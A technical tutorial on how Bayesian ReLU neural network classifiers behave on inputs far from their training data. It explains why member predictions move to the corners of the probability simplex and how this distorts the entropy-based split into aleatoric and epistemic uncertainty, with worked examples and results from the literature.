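# Bayesian ReLU networks far from their training data: how to read a posterior that sits at the corners of the probability simplex

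## What a Bayesian classifier reports: label noise, ignorance and the probability simplex

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting of them. When it classifies an input, each plausible setting of the weights produces its own list of class probabilities. Researchers use the spread of these predictions to separate two reasons for doubt about a label: the label itself may be partly random, or there may be too little training data to determine the class probabilities. This separation becomes difficult in networks built from ReLU units, a very common design, when the input is far from all the training data. Almost every setting of the weights then gives one class a probability close to 1, but different settings may favor different classes.

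Suppose a classifier takes a handful of blood concentrations and assigns a patient one of three diseases, A, B or C. It has five members, that is, five complete networks with different weights. A laboratory sends its results per litre, the form expects them per decilitre, and nobody notices, so every value is ten times too large. No patient in the training data had values like these. The members give the following probabilities:

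| Member | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The average of the five rows, called the predictive distribution, is (0.204, 0.398, 0.398). A doctor who saw only this average would think B and C were equally likely and A about half as likely as either. The doctor would need to see the rows to know that no member gives anything close to that average.

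### From weights to a point on the simplex

Each member passes the input through layers of units. A ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit) takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise: max(0, w·x + b). The last layer has no such cut-off. It outputs one real number per class, and these numbers are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

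p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. In the blood example, a member gives one disease a probability of 0.98 when that disease's logit is about 4.6 higher than each of the other two. If the gap doubles to 9.2, the probability rises to 0.9998.

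For K classes, softmax outputs a point on the probability simplex, the set of vectors of K non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The simplex is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three. Each corner gives one class probability 1, and the centre gives all classes the same probability. Finite logits never reach a corner exactly, so "at a corner" means too close to it for the difference to matter.

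Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, plotted 50 predictions from an ensemble of separately trained networks on the triangle for a classic dataset of three iris species. One test flower had petal measurements at which two of the species overlap. Most of the predictions for it fell between the corners of those two species, and some fell in the centre. In the blood example, by contrast, all five points are in the corners.

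### Where the members come from

Bayes' rule supplies the distribution over weights. One starts from a prior p(θ), which is a distribution over the weights θ before any data come in, and multiplies it by the likelihood p(D | θ), the probability that a network with those weights gives to the labels in the training data D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ).

The left-hand side is the posterior. The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. The formula is hard to compute with because, as Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) explain in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, the posterior has an extremely large number of dimensions and often several separate peaks. Practitioners therefore use a finite number of members, which they usually get by sampling, by drawing from a Gaussian approximation, or by training an ensemble.

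Sampling here means Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm takes a random walk through the space of weights that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The user keeps some of the sets of weights it visits as members. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Gillis and Trappenberg rate this method as more faithful to the true posterior than the common fitted approximations, but computationally demanding and sensitive to the algorithm's settings.

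The Laplace approximation takes less computation. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) starts from a network trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty on large weights. The training loss equals minus the logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, so training moves the weights towards a peak of the posterior. The method then centres a Gaussian on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so it is narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply. Each set of weights drawn from this Gaussian is one member of the ensemble. The method can be applied to a network that is already trained, including one trained by somebody else. Variational inference also produces an approximate posterior, typically a Gaussian, but finds it by optimisation and often treats the weights as independent of one another.

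To build an ensemble, one trains the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and treats the resulting networks as if they were draws from the posterior, without computing the posterior explicitly. Training takes a lot of compute, so these ensembles usually have only five to ten members.

Members produced by different methods are not interchangeable. Cheng and colleagues compared approximate methods on three image datasets, under four families of prior, and found that the choice of method usually affected performance more than the choice of prior. For ensembles, *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles of classifiers, points out that batch size, weight decay and learning rate all change how much the members differ, and that people normally choose these settings without considering this effect. How strongly five members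 disagree about a patient therefore depends partly on the method and settings used to produce them.

What every method has in common is the step from weights to the simplex. Hold the input x fixed. The network's output then depends on the weights alone, and the map

θ ↦ softmax(f_θ(x)),

where f_θ(x) stands for the logits, sends each setting of the weights to one point on the simplex. Draw the weights at random from the posterior and the point is random too. The probability that it falls in some region of the simplex is simply the posterior probability of all the weight settings that the map sends into that region. This holds for any posterior, whether it is a Gaussian, a mixture of many peaks or a list of five networks, and it is why the literature speaks of a second-order distribution: a distribution over probability distributions.

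Training fixes the posterior over weights, so it is the same for every input, including the patient's garbled blood values. Changing the input changes only the map from weights to points on the simplex. If those points pile up in the corners for strange inputs, the explanation has to involve that map, and therefore how a ReLU network turns large inputs into logits.

### Far inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

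"Strange" can mean far or out-of-distribution. A far input is δx, where x is any input and the scale factor δ is a large number. As δ grows, δx moves outward along a straight line. The laboratory's mistake multiplied a patient's values by δ = 10. An out-of-distribution input is any input unlike the training data, whatever the cause. For example, one of the test flowers of Ulmer and colleagues lay in the empty space roughly midway between the three species. It resembled nothing in the training data, but it was not far away in any direction.

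The vocabulary of benchmarks makes the confusion worse. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compare uncertainty methods in the software package *probly*. They test networks trained on the photo collection ImageNet against "near" and "far" out-of-distribution data. The far data come from two other image collections, one of plants and animals and one of textures, and are far only in content. Their pixel values are not scaled up, so a photograph of tree bark has values in the same range as a photograph of a dog. A good score on such a test is therefore little evidence of what happens as δ grows.

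Distance from the training data alone also doesn't determine how much to doubt the label. Heiss and colleagues imagine a record of electronic components at temperatures from 10 to 120 °C, in which every component above 100 °C failed. A component at 500 °C is far from that data, but we can still be rather sure that it will fail.

### Label noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty, also called label noise, is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if one knew the true class probabilities at the input. Suppose that among all patients with a certain set of blood values, 70 percent have disease B and 30 percent have disease C. Someone who knew these figures and always answered B would still be wrong about three patients in ten. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists noisy sensors, random processes and disagreement between the people who label the data as sources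 of this uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the true class probabilities are. Data from three patients are too few to distinguish a probability of 70 percent from one of 50 percent. Data from three thousand would give a fairly precise estimate, but predicting the more likely class would still be wrong about 30 percent of the time. More training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

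The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Heiss and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, so the label noise is high. Including the location as a feature removes much of that noise. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the features and the class of models. For a fixed set of features, though, the label at a given input is either noisy or not, and it is noisy exactly when the true probability vector lies away from the corners of the simplex.

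### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a probability vector p it is

H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

with 0 · ln 0 taken as 0. It is zero at a corner of the simplex and largest at the centre, where it equals ln K. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. Many papers use base 2 and give bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

For M members with probability vectors p₁, …, p_M and average p̄, the standard decomposition is:

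- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the average vector;
- aleatoric uncertainty = (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) / M, the average of the members' entropies, or expected entropy;
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

The difference is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is never negative, because the entropy of the averaged vector is at least the average of the members' entropies, and it is zero exactly when all the members give the same vector.

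The formula began as a way to choose which data to label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, looked for the unlabelled example whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. They rewrote that expected reduction as the entropy of the average prediction minus the expected entropy. This difference, the mutual information, is high where the average prediction is spread across classes but each setting of the parameters gives one class a high probability. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied the same split to Bayesian neural networks. They read the mutual information as the epistemic part of the uncertainty and the expected entropy, which Houlsby and colleagues had used only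 as a term to subtract, as the aleatoric part, an estimate of noise.

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Take six members and three classes, and compare three idealised sets.

In the centre set, every member gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each has entropy −3 × (1/3) × ln(1/3) = ln 3 = 1.099 nats, so the expected entropy is 1.099. The average vector is also (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the total entropy is 1.099 and the epistemic part, total minus expected, is zero.

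In the split set, two members give (1, 0, 0), two give (0, 1, 0) and two give (0, 0, 1). Every member has entropy 0, so the expected entropy is 0. The average vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the total uncertainty is 1.099, all of it epistemic.

In the one-corner set all six members give (1, 0, 0). The average is the same vector, and every term is zero.

| Members | Average vector | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
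|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre set | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |
| Split set | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |
| One-corner set | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood example | (0.204, 0.398, 0.398) | 1.058 | 0.112 | 0.946 |

The last row applies the same steps to the five members of the blood example from the beginning. Each member's entropy is −0.98 ln 0.98 − 2 × 0.01 ln 0.01, or 0.020 + 0.092 = 0.112 nats. The blood example therefore resembles the split set, except that its members are slightly less certain and divide unevenly among the classes. About nine tenths of its total uncertainty is epistemic.

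The centre set and the split set average to the same predictive distribution, but the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric in the centre set and entirely epistemic in the split set. The split set also has the highest epistemic score possible with three classes, since mutual information cannot exceed ln K. Heiss and colleagues compare the centre set to several doctors who are each too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and the split set to several doctors whose diagnoses contradict one another. If the centre set is right, more patients of the same kind will not help, and the hospital needs a new test that separates the diseases. If the split set is right, the hospital needs more labelled patients with similar blood values.

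So far the decomposition does what one would want, but the zero in the aleatoric column is a problem. Taken at face value, it means that patients with these blood values all have the same disease and we just don't know which one. But the zero is calculated only from the members' vectors. If the true probabilities at that input were 0, 0.7 and 0.3, the true label noise would be 0.61 nats and the score would still be zero. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the expected entropy as the learner's current best guess of the noise, and add that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. Whether the guess is good in this case depends on whether the members went to the corners because the training data contained evidence that such labels are free of noise, or for some reason unrelated to noise. In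 two short remarks about ReLU networks far from their training data, Heiss and colleagues raise the question of whether a split over the corners at such an input shows that the label there is noise-free.

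## Step one: follow a single ReLU network as the input moves away

A single member with fixed weights is enough to show why members end up in the corners, so we don't need the posterior yet. We feed this network the patient's blood values as they are, then ten times too large, then a hundred times too large.

### A network made of straight pieces

A ReLU unit is either off, when it outputs zero, or on, when it passes on its weighted sum unchanged. A network with one input and two units shows what follows from this:

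f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1).

Below 0 both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first is on, and the slope is 1. Above 1 both are on, and the slope stays at 1 − 2 = −1 because no unit is left to switch.

Larger networks work the same way. Take one hidden layer with weights W₁ and constants b₁, followed by an output layer with W₂ and b₂. For a given input, write a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix S. The logits are then

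f(x) = W₂ S (W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Vx + a,

with V = W₂SW₁ and a = W₂Sb₁ + b₂. While no unit switches, V and a do not change, and the network is an affine function of its input (a linear function plus a constant). A deeper network has one on/off matrix per layer, but the product is still a single V and a single a. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the pieces out in this form. They note that convolutional layers, residual layers and average or max pooling all preserve it.

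The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a linear region. N hidden units have at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. To see why, note that a first-layer unit is on exactly when w·x + b > 0, which is true on one side of a flat boundary. With the first layer's pattern fixed, the sums in the second layer are affine in x, so they also change sign at flat boundaries, and the same holds for each later layer. Flat boundaries therefore cut the input space into the regions, and cutting a convex set along a flat boundary leaves convex sets.

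In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) counted the linear pieces in small trained networks. They fitted the function x² with a single layer of twelve ReLU units, which allows at most twelve breakpoints. The network made real use of ten breakpoints when trained on 5 points and all twelve when trained on 150. The error fell by a factor of about eight, mostly because the extra data moved the breakpoints to better places. Beyond the outermost breakpoint, such a network continues in a straight line, while x² keeps curving.

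### Why the ray settles in one region

Now let δ grow from zero and follow the ray δx. Suppose the ray is in some region at δ = 3 and again at δ = 8. The region is convex, so it contains the whole stretch in between. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back later. Since there are only finitely many regions, it must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is a straight line in δ:

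z_k(δ) = s_k δ + a_k, with slope s_k = v_k · x,

where v_k is row k of V.

The ray need not start at the origin. If the laboratory got only one blood value wrong, the input would move along x₀ + δu, where u points along that measurement, and the same argument would hold with slopes v_k · u. Standardising the inputs by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation does not avoid the problem either. Both numbers are fixed once the network is in use, so standardising shifts and stretches the ray but leaves it straight.

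### From straight lines to a corner

Hein and colleagues proved that if V has no two identical rows in any linear region, then for almost every x, the softmax output at δx tends to a corner of the simplex as δ grows.

Let k be the class with the largest slope in the final region. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z_k) gives

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−[(s_k − s_l) δ + a_k − a_l])),

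where the sum runs over the other classes l. If the largest slope is unique, every difference s_k − s_l is positive. Each square bracket then grows without limit, each exponential goes to zero, and p_k goes to 1.

The words "almost every" exclude inputs where two classes tie. Classes k and l have equal slopes only when (v_k − v_l) · x = 0. Because the two rows differ, this equation defines a hyperplane through the origin, which has zero volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, and so finitely many such hyperplanes. An input drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore misses them all with probability 1.

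For a worked example, return to the three diseases and suppose that one member's final region already begins at δ = 1, with these logits:

- z_A = 0.3δ + 1.0
- z_B = 0.5δ + 0.2
- z_C = 0.1δ + 0.6

| δ | Logits (A, B, C) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.477 | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 4.0, 5.2, 1.6 | 0.227 | 0.753 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 31.0, 50.2, 10.6 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

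At the patient's true values, the member gives A the highest probability, but one well below 1. The lines for A and B cross at δ = 4, and after that B leads. The constants a_k put A ahead near the data but soon stop mattering, and at a large distance the class with the largest slope leads. This holds even if all three logits fall as δ grows, in which case the class whose logit falls most slowly leads.

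### Why a temperature only delays this

Temperature scaling is a common fix for overconfident classifiers. It divides all the logits by a constant T, chosen on held-out data, before applying softmax. A T above 1 moves every output towards the centre of the simplex.

Dividing the logits by T reduces their slopes along the ray from s_k to s_k / T, but the steepest slope is still the steepest, so the proof still holds. In the example, B reaches 99.9% confidence when its logit is about 6.9 above A's. This happens at δ ≈ 39 without scaling and at δ ≈ 349 with T = 10. The drawback is that scaling also lowers confidence for ordinary patients. At δ = 1, the probability of A drops from 0.477 to 0.347, barely above one third.

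Hein and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and add that letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because its confidence at these inputs is high. *JUCAL* criticizes standard calibration more broadly, because it cannot change how inputs rank by uncertainty. For temperature scaling, this is exactly true with two classes. With three or more, changing T can reverse the order of some pairs of inputs, but no fixed T can keep the predicted probabilities away from the corner as δ grows. To do that, T would have to depend on the input and grow at least in proportion to δ.

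### How far is far?

The theorem guarantees that for any required confidence some δ is large enough, but it does not give the value of δ. Hein and colleagues measured it on image classifiers trained on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They took images of uniform random noise, multiplied all the pixel values by a growing factor, and recorded the smallest factor at which the network gave some class 99.9% probability. The table gives the median over 10,000 trials. They repeated the search on networks they had trained to give low confidence on noise.

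| Training data | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, noise training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

These results come from the modest networks of 2018–19, so the factors may not hold for other models. They do show that the distance that counts as "far" can be quite small. With ordinary training, three of the four medians are below ten, about the size of the laboratory's unit error. However, the starting images were already noise, so the factors measure distance from a noise image, not from a typical digit or photograph.

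The theorem also holds for the noise-trained MNIST network, but the median factor is so large that no realistic input would reach it. Whether the limit matters in practice depends on the differences between the slopes, which training can make very small. But on CIFAR-100, the same kind of training did not change the median.

### Where the theorem does not apply

If the two steepest lines have exactly the same slope, the gap between them stops growing. Suppose that in the example A's slope were 0.5, like B's. C's probability would still go to zero, but A's logit would stay 0.8 above B's, and the probabilities would settle at 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B, on an edge of the triangle. If all the logits are constant along the ray, the softmax output does not change. This happens, for instance, when the network gives zero weight to the growing measurement. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine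 identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. They do not prove this, but it is plausible because nothing in ordinary training pushes two slopes to be exactly equal.

The network can represent constant label noise along the ray only in this same exceptional case. Suppose the true label probabilities were 70% B and 30% C at every distance. To match them, the network would have to keep B's logit ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 above C's all the way along the ray, which requires the two logits to have exactly equal slopes.

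The limit also cannot be reached when the input domain is bounded. Pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so a bright image cannot be made a hundred times brighter and remain valid, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images. But when they projected the scaled-up noise back into the permitted range, the ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting valid images for every dataset. Noise training reduced the share to between 0 and 3.4% on three datasets but only to 50.2% on SVHN.

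If the last hidden layer uses tanh instead of ReLU, its outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the logits cannot exceed a limit set by the weights of the output layer. The softmax output then stays at least a fixed distance from the corners, though this distance can be tiny. With 100 tanh units and weights that differ by 0.1 between two classes, the units alone can produce a logit gap of 10, which gives a probability of 0.99995 when there are only two classes. A smooth but unbounded activation does not limit the logits in this way. Rocha and colleagues measured a network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that it diverged on both sides, even though GELU is almost linear for large positive sums and almost zero for large negative ones. They also caution that the ReLU theory does not carry over automatically to smooth activations.

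Normalisation can also bound the logits, if the network computes it afresh for each input. A layer norm takes a vector of numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Applied directly to the input, it cancels δ. A patient whose results were all ten times too large would get the same prediction as with the correct results, because the mean and standard deviation would also be ten times too large. Placed after the first layer, it makes the logits level off as δ grows. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that if an infinitely wide network has one layer norm anywhere and is trained to convergence, its output stays bounded over all inputs for any finite training set. For standard infinitely wide networks, there is always some training set for which the output is unbounded. Batch normalisation usually gives no such bound, because at test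 time it uses stored averages from training, which makes it an affine step. As with tanh, bounded logits can still mean high confidence.

### What training adds

The argument so far uses only the architecture, so it holds for a network with random weights as well as a trained one. It doesn't establish where the final region begins. In principle, a network could bend many times between the training data and the final region, and we could then infer little from the limit about an input at δ = 10. Rocha and colleagues stress that what a ReLU network can represent and what gradient descent finds are different questions. Research on the second suggests that the straight stretch usually begins early.

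Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions just outside the range of the training data. The lines explained more than 99% of the variance in every case, and the pattern persisted across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. The researchers also proved that the slope of the predictions along a ray from the origin approaches a final value for networks with one hidden layer, assuming infinite width, very small training steps and a squared-error loss. At distance t from the origin, the slope differs from that value by an amount of order 1/t, so doubling the distance roughly halves the difference.

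A line of work by Jakob Heiss, Josef Teichmann and Hanna Wutte explains why the straight stretch tends to continue the trend at the edge of the data. It starts from a classical method of curve fitting, the smoothing spline, which chooses the function f that minimises

Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx.

The first term rewards closeness to the data and the second penalises bending. Beyond the last data point, a bend would increase the penalty without improving the fit, so the spline continues in a straight line with the slope it had at that point.

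*How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2019) proves that some ReLU networks behave almost like this. These networks have one input and one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights stay at their random starting values, and only the last layer learns. Gradient descent on the squared error, started near zero, then leads to a slightly adapted smoothing spline. The penalty on bending comes from the way the weights move during training, not from a term in the loss, so it is called implicit regularisation. In a test with 16 noisy points from a sine curve, the trained network and the ordinary spline almost coincided over the range of the data.

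Far outside that range they separated. "Continues the trend" is only loosely true because the penalty on a bend depends on how densely the random first layer places its breakpoints there. The function is exactly straight where there are no breakpoints, but there may still be some just outside the data. If all the training labels equal 1, an ordinary spline continues as a flat line, while the network with a penalty on its weights turns up or down on both sides in a U shape.

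Later papers bring the theory closer to the classifiers in question. In Part II of the same work, Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2023) allow many inputs. The learned function becomes a sum of smooth functions that each vary in only one direction, and the penalty applies to the bending of each. This result covers classification losses for weight decay, the usual explicit penalty on large weights, but the result for gradient descent without any penalty still assumes squared error. In *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*, Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021) treat deep networks in which all the layers learn, again with weight decay. In their formula, a bend at distance r from the origin is penalized √(r² + 1) times as much as one at the origin, or about ten times as much at r = 10. The extra penalty disappears if weight decay leaves out the constants b, although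 they expect gradient descent started near zero to have a similar effect in practice.

Heiss and colleagues cite these papers in *JUCAL* when they write that ReLU networks extrapolate their logits "almost linearly in a certain sense". The qualification is fair, because the exact theorems concern very wide networks under particular kinds of training. For an ordinary classifier, the early start of the straight stretch is an observed tendency. The predicted probabilities eventually approach a corner regardless, because this follows from the architecture and the condition on the rows.

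A straight continuation can also have the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear targets. The networks extrapolated well when the training inputs covered all directions around the origin, but the errors were much larger when one feature had the same value in every training example or when the inputs took only negative values in some dimensions. If a feature never varies, the data contain no information about the slope along it, so that slope comes from the network's starting weights and regularisation.

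## Step two: work out where the whole posterior goes and what the scores then say

A posterior is a distribution over networks. Each network's logits follow straight lines that take its predicted probabilities to a corner, and the corner can differ between networks. We now need to work out how much of the posterior goes to each corner, how fast it gets there, and how the averages and entropies change along the way.

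### The limit for any posterior

Draw weights θ from the posterior and follow the ray δx. Once this member has entered its final region, its logits are

z_k(δ) = s_k(θ) δ + a_k(θ).

The slopes depend on the random weights, so they are random too. Let k*(θ) be the class with the largest slope, and assume that two classes tie for the largest slope with posterior probability zero. Almost every member then tends to the corner of its own class k*(θ). The distribution over the simplex therefore tends to a mixture of corners, in which corner k has weight

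q_k = P(k*(θ) = k | D),

the posterior probability that class k has the largest slope.

The members get there at different distances. A member whose two largest slopes are nearly equal can still give middling probabilities at δ = 1000, so there may be no distance at which the whole posterior sits in the corners. But choose any tolerance, say that some class must have at least 99.9%, and the share of members that miss it shrinks to zero as δ grows. Probabilities and entropies are bounded, so this shrinking share stops mattering to the averages. The limits of the scores follow:

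- the predictive distribution tends to (q₁, …, q_K);
- the expected entropy tends to 0;
- the total entropy and the mutual information both tend to H(q) = −Σ q_k ln q_k.

In the blood example, one member gives A the highest probability, two give it to B and two give it to C. If each member's most probable disease also has that member's largest slope, the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. As the patient's values moved further out, the aleatoric score would then fall from 0.112 nats to zero and the epistemic score would rise from 0.946 to 1.055.

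The argument holds for the exact posterior, a Gaussian approximation, an ensemble and the prior. The method affects the weights q_k and how quickly the mass approaches the corners, but the mass ends up there in every case. In an ensemble of five networks, for instance, every q_k is a multiple of 0.2. For the Bayesian version, Heiss and colleagues say cautiously that, far from the training distribution, most of the posterior mass is in the corners. In the limit, all of the mass is in the corners, as long as ties have probability zero.

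That condition is easy to check when only the last layer is random. The hidden layers are fixed, and far from the training data their outputs grow in proportion to a fixed vector u. The difference between two slopes is a weighted sum of the entries of u. If the last-layer weights are Gaussian with a full-rank covariance and u is not zero, this difference is Gaussian with positive variance, so it equals zero with probability zero.

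When all layers are random, a rare exception is a member whose hidden units all switch off along the ray. Its logits stay constant, so it never reaches a corner. With one hidden layer and a prior symmetric around zero, each unit ends up off with probability one half, so the probability that 20 independent units all do is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Training changes this probability, but in a wide network it is unlikely to become large enough to matter.

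### Two classes and a Gaussian slope

With two classes, the first class has probability σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the difference between the two logits. We leave out the constant term in z because it has no effect in the limit. If the slope of z has a Gaussian posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, then z is Gaussian with mean mδ and standard deviation sδ, which both grow in proportion to the distance.

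The function σ rises from near 0 to near 1 within a few units of z = 0. Compared with a spread of sδ, those few units become negligible, and σ acts like a step. The predictive probability therefore tends to the probability that z is positive, which is

Φ(m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

A member with logit difference z has entropy h(z), which is ln 2 at z = 0 and practically zero once |z| exceeds about ten. Only members close to z = 0 therefore contribute to the expected entropy. For large δ, the density of z there is roughly constant at φ(m/s)/(sδ), where φ is the standard Gaussian density, so the expected entropy is approximately φ(m/s)/(sδ) times the area under h.

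To find the area, note that the derivative of the entropy with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. The chain rule gives h′(z) = −z σ′(z). Integration by parts then turns the area into

∫ h(z) dz = −∫ z h′(z) dz = ∫ z² σ′(z) dz.

The function σ′ is the density of the standard logistic distribution, which has mean zero, so the last integral is the variance of that distribution, π²/3 or about 3.29. Hence

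expected entropy ≈ (π²/3) · φ(m/s) / (sδ).

Take m = 0.5 and s = 1, and let the final region begin at δ = 1. Integrating numerically gives these values, with entropies in nats:

| δ | Predictive probability | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Members between 5% and 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.61 | 2% |
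| Limit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0% |

The average and the total hardly change along this ray, so the tenfold unit error barely shows in those two columns. But the split between the two kinds of uncertainty reverses, with most of the total aleatoric at δ = 1 and most of it epistemic at δ = 10. No new data justify this change, which happens only because the same members have moved further along their straight lines.

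The expected entropy declines slowly with distance. At δ = 100, a single member with slope 0.5 has an entropy of about 10⁻²⁰ nats, while the average over the posterior is still 0.012. Most of this average comes from the few members whose slopes lie within about 2.9/δ of zero, which give both classes probabilities between 5% and 95%. The share of such members falls only in proportion to 1/δ. At a large distance, the aleatoric score therefore measures how many members have slopes near zero. For a non-Gaussian posterior, the same formula holds with φ(m/s)/s replaced by the posterior density of the slope at zero, provided this density is continuous there.

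With only a few members, the score depends largely on chance. At δ = 10, about 32% of five-member draws from this posterior have no member between 5% and 95%, and their expected entropy is close to zero. A single member near 50% would add 0.14 nats. At δ = 100, the share of draws with no member between 5% and 95% rises to 90%.

### A modest average of certain members

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved the best-known result about this limit. It concerns the averaged prediction of a two-class ReLU network with Gaussian weights. Their main tool is the probit approximation, which replaces σ(z) by Φ(√(π/8) · z) because the average of Φ over a Gaussian has a closed form. If z has mean μ_z and variance v, the averaged probability is approximately

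σ( μ_z / √(1 + πv/8) ).

When all the layers are random, they first linearize the network in its weights around the trained values, which makes z Gaussian. In the final region, μ_z grows like δ and v like δ², so the fraction stops growing and tends to m / (s√(π/8)). For m = 0.5 and s = 1, the approximate probability tends to 0.690 and the exact one to 0.691.

If only the last layer is random, the limit has a bound that does not depend on the input. Let μ be the mean and Σ the covariance of the last-layer weights, and let the hidden outputs grow like δu. The mean slope is μ·u, which is at most ‖μ‖‖u‖. The variance of the slope is uᵀΣu, which is at least λ_min‖u‖², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The length of u cancels, so

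limiting confidence ≤ σ( ‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min / 8) ).

Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound when all layers are random, with an extra factor for how sensitive the network's slope is to its weights.

Both bounds are strictly below 1, whereas a single network's confidence tends to 1. But if ‖μ‖ = 3 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, the last-layer bound is only about 10⁻²¹ below 1. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, acknowledges that the bound can be loose. It adds infinitely many ReLU features so that the variance grows like δ³ and the average tends to equal probabilities.

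The theorem also doesn't imply that confidence falls with distance. For networks without bias constants, the proof shows that the averaged confidence in the final region never decreases as δ grows and approaches its limit from below. Confidence in the table above likewise rises, from 0.60 at δ = 1 to 0.69 further out.

Kristiadi and colleagues considered their proof difficult to extend to more than two classes and tested that case by experiment instead. A qualitative version of the result follows from the mixture of corners. If the last-layer weights are Gaussian with full-rank covariance and u is not zero, every class has some chance of having the largest slope, so every q_k is positive and the largest is below 1. This argument doesn't give a useful value for the largest q_k, so the experiments are still needed.

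They used 2,000 images of uniform noise with all pixel values multiplied by 2,000, and recorded the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. The table gives its mean over the images, in percent. The last column is for a Laplace approximation over all layers that compresses the covariance into Kronecker factors.

| Training data | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
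|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 55.6 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 27.5 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 37.1 |

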